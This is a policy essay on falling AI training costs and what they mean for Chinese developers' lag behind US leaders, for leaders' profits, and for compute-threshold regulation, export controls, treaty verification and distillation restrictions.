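China's own chips are improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, though perhaps at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

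A change in American policy could have a faster effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

A shortage of chips may also lead to better methods. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the company will have partly made up for its lack of chips. But an efficient design helps it catch up only until the leaders adopt something similar.

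The same problem limits the effect of published methods. Moonshot released K3's weights, code and some of its training software, but not its data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Other followers gain the most because they have more to learn, but American companies can use the same material while keeping their own methods private. Such releases probably narrow the gaps between followers more than they narrow the followers' gap with the leaders.

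Companies' unpublished knowledge spreads mainly when employees change jobs, according to Pilz and colleagues. Ho cites researchers who moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but notes that people also move to richer companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Over the next year, the gap seems more likely to widen than to narrow if the limits on overseas computing hold. Losing rented chips can delay a training run immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. The outlook after 2028 is much less clear. Followers would still reach old capability levels, but later.

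### Can leaders make money from a short lead?

A developer that stays the same distance ahead of its rivals may not keep making the same profits. Suppose it spends $6 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and $200 million a month afterwards. With an eight-month lead, the developer makes $2.8 billion on the model in the first year, after paying for development. With a four-month lead, it loses $400 million, even if its newest model is always the best available.

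ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argues that cheaper followers could erode the high profits investors expected, partly because few companies could afford to build a frontier model. If followers can repeatedly come close for less, that expense no longer protects the leaders, who have to keep paying it while competition pushes down their prices. *Unit economics vs the singularity* adds that customers can switch models more easily than they can switch most business software, so developers would end up competing on price if progress slowed.

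Some customers have already switched. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and said this saved it millions of dollars. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, further trained an older Kimi model for legal work. The resulting model fully completed 15 of 100 tasks for $84, while a Claude Opus model completed 14 for $954.

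The leaders may still be able to charge a premium, because a cheap substitute eliminates it only when the older level of performance is good enough. Both models in the Harvey result failed about 85% of the tasks, so law firms would have good reason to pay more for a model that completed most of them.

More expensive models could bring in much of the revenue even if they handled a small share of the work. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. Mozilla's technology chief said in the same article that cheaper models can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much for many routine tasks. If each of the remaining 5% of queries cost 50 times as much, they would account for 72% of spending. At ten times the price, they would account for 34%.

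Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers have been willing to pay this kind of premium. It reached an annual rate of $30 billion by April 2026, and the research firm Sacra estimated $47 billion by May, according to VKTR. Wing's *Kimi* reports that Anthropic received 61% of spending and processed 32% of tokens on gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models. Gateway customers therefore paid about 3.3 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's. Wing attributes Anthropic's sales partly to the tools around its models and the trust of business customers, which a rival can't copy by matching a benchmark score.

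But both revenue figures predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight competitors, so they can't show whether the premium lasted after those models came out. High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. The investor Tunguz (2026) expected Anthropic to report its first profitable quarter in the summer, while VKTR reported that OpenAI was projecting a $14 billion loss for the year.

The followers' prices are another sign that frontier AI hasn't yet become a cheap commodity. Tunguz calculates that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2 in July, although the cheapest cost 90% less. Moonshot charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Competition between independent hosts could still lower the price of K3.1 Pro. The leaders would then have to rely on customers who need a better model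 or value the product built around it.

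## What should policymakers change when a capability gets cheaper?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. When a capability starts to need less compute, the coverage of those laws changes even if nobody amends them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and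 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Their laws impose the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Compute is a convenient regulatory trigger because developers have to plan it before anyone can test a model's abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU expects developers to know before training ends that a model will exceed the compute threshold, since they must reserve computing capacity in advance.

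Most of the best-known cheap models are near or below these thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, a third of the EU's threshold. V4 took almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K3 took about 2 × 10²⁵ if Moonshot used a similar amount of text. On that estimate, the EU's presumption covers K3, but K3 used only a fifth of the compute that would bring it under the state laws, even though it trailed the frontier by only four to six months.

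### How a fixed threshold ages

The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. The table shows how three rates in that range would affect a fixed threshold. The last column shows the compute a developer would need at the end of 2026 to match what 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve three years earlier, around the time EU negotiators chose that threshold.

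| Yearly factor | Tenfold fall | Thousandfold fall | Equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years | 10²² |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The bottom row can't be right over a period this long. At ordinary utilisation and prices, 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $100, a little more than training nanochat, which only matches GPT-2. A rate of 60× may describe the first months after a model reaches a new level, but lawmakers should plan for something closer to the first two rows.

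Whether to raise or lower an ageing threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it as training runs grow, or the law will cover more and more ordinary models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. US states will face the same problem later. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

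A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower the threshold, because each year a smaller training run is enough to produce that ability. The regulator can't use the same threshold to keep its caseload small. If the EU adopted the states' figure to reduce its caseload, its rules would probably no longer cover K3.

### Ways around a training threshold

Distillation lets a developer stay under a compute threshold by training on a stronger model's outputs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for training compute savings of up to 10× when a developer reuses an existing model. At the full 10×, a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would count as 2 × 10²⁵. This allowance is cautious, since Epoch AI thinks distillation saves less than tenfold across broad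 abilities.

Developers can also improve someone else's open-weight model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about 5% of the total chip time. If another company had done that work, its compute use would have been far below the threshold, even though it had produced one of the best reasoning models of its day.

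The other way to get around a training threshold is to use more compute when running the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. This would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a criminal may need only one good answer. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. If the same trade-off holds for hacking, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute would cost about $120 to $1,200.

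*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold with a British code of practice and a revoked American order, and finds that none attaches obligations to inference. It describes training thresholds as useful for a first screen but insufficient on their own.

### Repairing the thresholds

The simplest fix is to update the compute threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, without a new law. California's process is slower. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, the threshold can already be wrong by a factor of ten when the department reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute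 Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold. A regulator would measure how much compute is now enough to pass a known test and adjust the threshold to match.

The Commission can also use capability tests to designate individual models below 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges them as capable as models above that threshold. This is the best way to address distillation and cheap training, because it applies however the developer cut costs. But the tests come after training, and benchmark scores are hard to translate into a level of risk.

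*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a broader measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, cutting training compute a hundredfold and raising inference compute a hundredfold would leave a developer's score unchanged. The measure is difficult to apply to open-weight models because their developers don't decide how long other people will run them.

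Some legislators have tried to regulate companies instead of models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a Michigan bill that would cover a model if its compute cost over $5 million and the developer had built more than $100 million worth of models in the past year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had R1 in mind. The $5 million condition would soon stop covering models like R1. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million in chip time, so after another tenfold fall in cost, a similar model would cost about $590,000, well below the threshold. The $100 million condition should remain useful for longer, because developers' total spending has been rising while the cost of each capability falls.

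Revenue is a worse test of risk. MiniMax had revenue of only $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, so the heaviest state duties would not have applied to it even if it had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Company-based rules can also miss small developers, which is partly why Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill.

New York's legislators considered a clause for distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but removed it. CSIS points out that the clause would have missed small, powerful models built with other techniques. A low compute threshold for simple reporting, combined with a power to impose heavier duties on any model that tests show is dangerous, would handle cheap training better than any of these rules alone.

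### The closing window

Thresholds matter even more to people who want governments to be able to stop AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still stop it if they later decided that the risks were unacceptable. Barnett considers a regime in which states ban training runs above a set size, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and inspect one another, while people can keep using existing models.

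A limit on training compute works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the limit are safe. Algorithmic progress weakens both conditions. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a developer needs about 46,000 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 25% utilisation. A cluster that size would be hard to hide. If the compute needed fell a thousandfold, 46 chips could train the model in the same time.

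Barnett classifies this loss as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could reverse a failure of chip monitoring. Controlling the use of a dangerous model would be much harder than preventing its training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would require restrictions on research itself.

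Erosion may be slower than that. Researchers measured the 3× to 60× range while training runs were growing and followers could learn from increasingly strong models. A cap on training would change both conditions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the long-run efficiency gain to methods that help more at larger scale, and distillation can't take followers past the best existing models once those stop improving. If only the 1.6× a year from small experiments remained, a thousandfold fall would take almost 15 years. However, nobody has observed AI research under a cap, and AI systems that automate research could make progress much faster.

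Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they have no reliable way to recognise the point of no return. The first steps Barnett proposes are much milder than a halt and include locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and holding talks between the United States and China. Some still have drawbacks. For example, steering small buyers towards cloud services instead of selling them chips would make universities and small companies more dependent on a few providers.

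An agreement would also need verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", which works roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors locate a country's AI chips and make sure they stay where they are.
2. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips do.
3. Inspectors check the register, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.
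4. The country shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

Cheaper training makes the last step harder. A country with a million chips has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 111 million of them, so inspectors have to account for 98.7% of the total to rule out a hidden run. If a thousandth of that compute is enough to train the same capability, they have to account for 99.999%.

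Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer text queries but not to train a large model together. They think many agreements could be verified given enough political will. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

### Do cheap models show that chip controls fail?

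DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the first American export controls allowed in 2022 and an updated version banned in October 2023. Critics of the controls argue that they achieve little if a Chinese company can come close to the frontier with a few million dollars' worth of computing, and that the shortage of chips may even have led the company to become more efficient. Ansari cites a researcher named Alexander, who makes the related argument that efficient open-weight models make controlling AI through compute partly obsolete because people can run them outside the large cloud companies.

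Amodei argued the opposite in January 2025. He said developers spend whatever they save on smarter models, so more chips still means better AI. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, and thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many, because smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He thought the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands. He also denied that they were the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, since its chip supply was not much more limited than that of American companies at the time.

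A drop in cost doesn't by itself show whether chip controls matter more or less. If efficiency rises equally for everyone, developers with fewer chips stay as far behind as before. The controls matter more only if the same gap gives a larger advantage at higher capability levels, for instance because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei argues that it does, but this doesn't follow from the drop in cost.

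Critics of export controls are right that the controls can't permanently keep any fixed capability from a country. Once 46 chips are enough to train a model that can write working cyberattacks, the controls can't stop a country from training one. But they can preserve a lead for much longer than they can block a particular capability.

The record since 2025 is hard to interpret. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, yet their best models of 2026 were only about four to eight months behind. The small gap fits the critics' view, but the controls had not really cut these developers off, since they were also renting Nvidia chips abroad and training on American models' outputs.

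The American licensing rule of November 2026 is a better test because it restricts that rented computing. If chips are the bottleneck, Chinese releases should become less frequent in 2027 and the lag should grow, especially for companies that depended on rented chips. If governments enforce the rule and the lag stays below about six months through 2027, the critics will have a much stronger case.

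Stronger safeguards against distillation and better Chinese chips could make the result harder to interpret. Figures for the training compute of new Chinese models would help to tell the explanations apart. If training runs shrank and the lag stayed the same, that would suggest that better methods can replace chips, while runs that kept growing would suggest that the developers had found chips elsewhere.

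### Using the months before a capability spreads

Controls can delay the spread of a capability but seldom prevent it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare defences. Cheaper training shortens the buffer, and a few months may be too little time to prepare.

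Events in 2026 support the objection. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and only about four months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete cyberattacks. In between, the White House considered reviewing such models before release, but according to CSIS, the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. By then, about half the time before GLM-5.3's release had passed. Illinois passed the strictest of the state laws in July, but it won't require independent audits until January 2028.

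Four months is still enough for some defences. Software companies can use a new model to find and fix flaws in their most important products if they get access early. But four months is far too short to develop vaccines or rebuild the computer systems of thousands of hospitals. For threats that need these slower defences, governments would have to prepare before any model has the capability, and use the buffer only to carry out existing plans.

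Policymakers could also require developers to tell the government about dangerous abilities as soon as they find them. In this case, that could have made the buffer up to six weeks longer, because Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview before the public knew of it.

### What restrictions on distillation would cost

Stopping the large-scale copying that American agencies allege would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat. If distillation saves a factor of three in training compute, losing it would set a follower back about six months at 10× a year. The delay could be shorter, because open-weight models are becoming good enough to serve as teachers.

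The least harmful measure is to look for coordinated groups of accounts and close them, as Anthropic did. Simple volume limits would not work well, because a limit low enough to stop MiniMax would also stop many legitimate businesses. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude over its whole campaign, while OpenAI was processing about 20 trillion a day for outside developers in March 2026.

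Identity checks would make it harder to open false accounts, but they work better for a few large customers renting clusters than for millions of automated requests. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does. Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most useful training material, but it prevents customers from seeing most of the text they pay for and outside researchers from studying how the model reaches its answers.

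Blocking whole groups does the most harm to legitimate users. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A rule like that shuts out foreign customers and researchers who have never copied anything. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, the block didn't prevent it.

A legal ban on training with another model's outputs would also affect legitimate projects such as Ai2's Olmo 3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The evidence justifies action against fraud and covert extraction, but a general ban would definitely harm research, and it is unclear how long it would delay the spread of capabilities.

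### Which responses depend on the rate

Policymakers can take some of these steps without knowing whether the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× or 60× a year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If transparency rules required developers to report their training compute, they would also help measure how fast the compute needed is falling.

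| Response | Does it depend on the rate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular updates to thresholds, and a power to designate models by capability | No | A fixed number goes out of date at every estimated rate |
| Reports of dangerous capabilities and serious incidents | No | Officials need the information however fast costs fall |
| Early access for defenders | No | It helps whether the buffer lasts months or years |
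| Locating large stocks of AI chips | Mostly not | It keeps later options open, though for less time if costs fall fast |
| The threshold's level and how often to revise it | Yes | A tenfold error builds up in about two years at 3×, or seven months at 60× |
| A treaty that caps training compute | Yes | The faster the fall, the sooner it needs restrictions on research |
| Chip controls meant to deny one specific capability | Yes | They may work for years at 3×, but only for months at 60× |
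| Broad restrictions on distillation | Indirectly | Their value depends on how much of the fall comes from distillation |

A single cheap model seldom justifies changing policies that depend on how fast costs fall, because it usually moves a reasonable estimate of that rate only slightly, for example from 4× to 5× a year. It does justify testing the model promptly, whatever its training cost, and checking whether existing rules cover it. Restrictions on research or on ordinary users' access should wait for better evidence, such as several independent developers beating the old trend for a year or more. The main exception is a model that already shows a dangerous ability. Officials then have to respond to that ability, and the model's training cost mostly affects how soon others will have a similar model.
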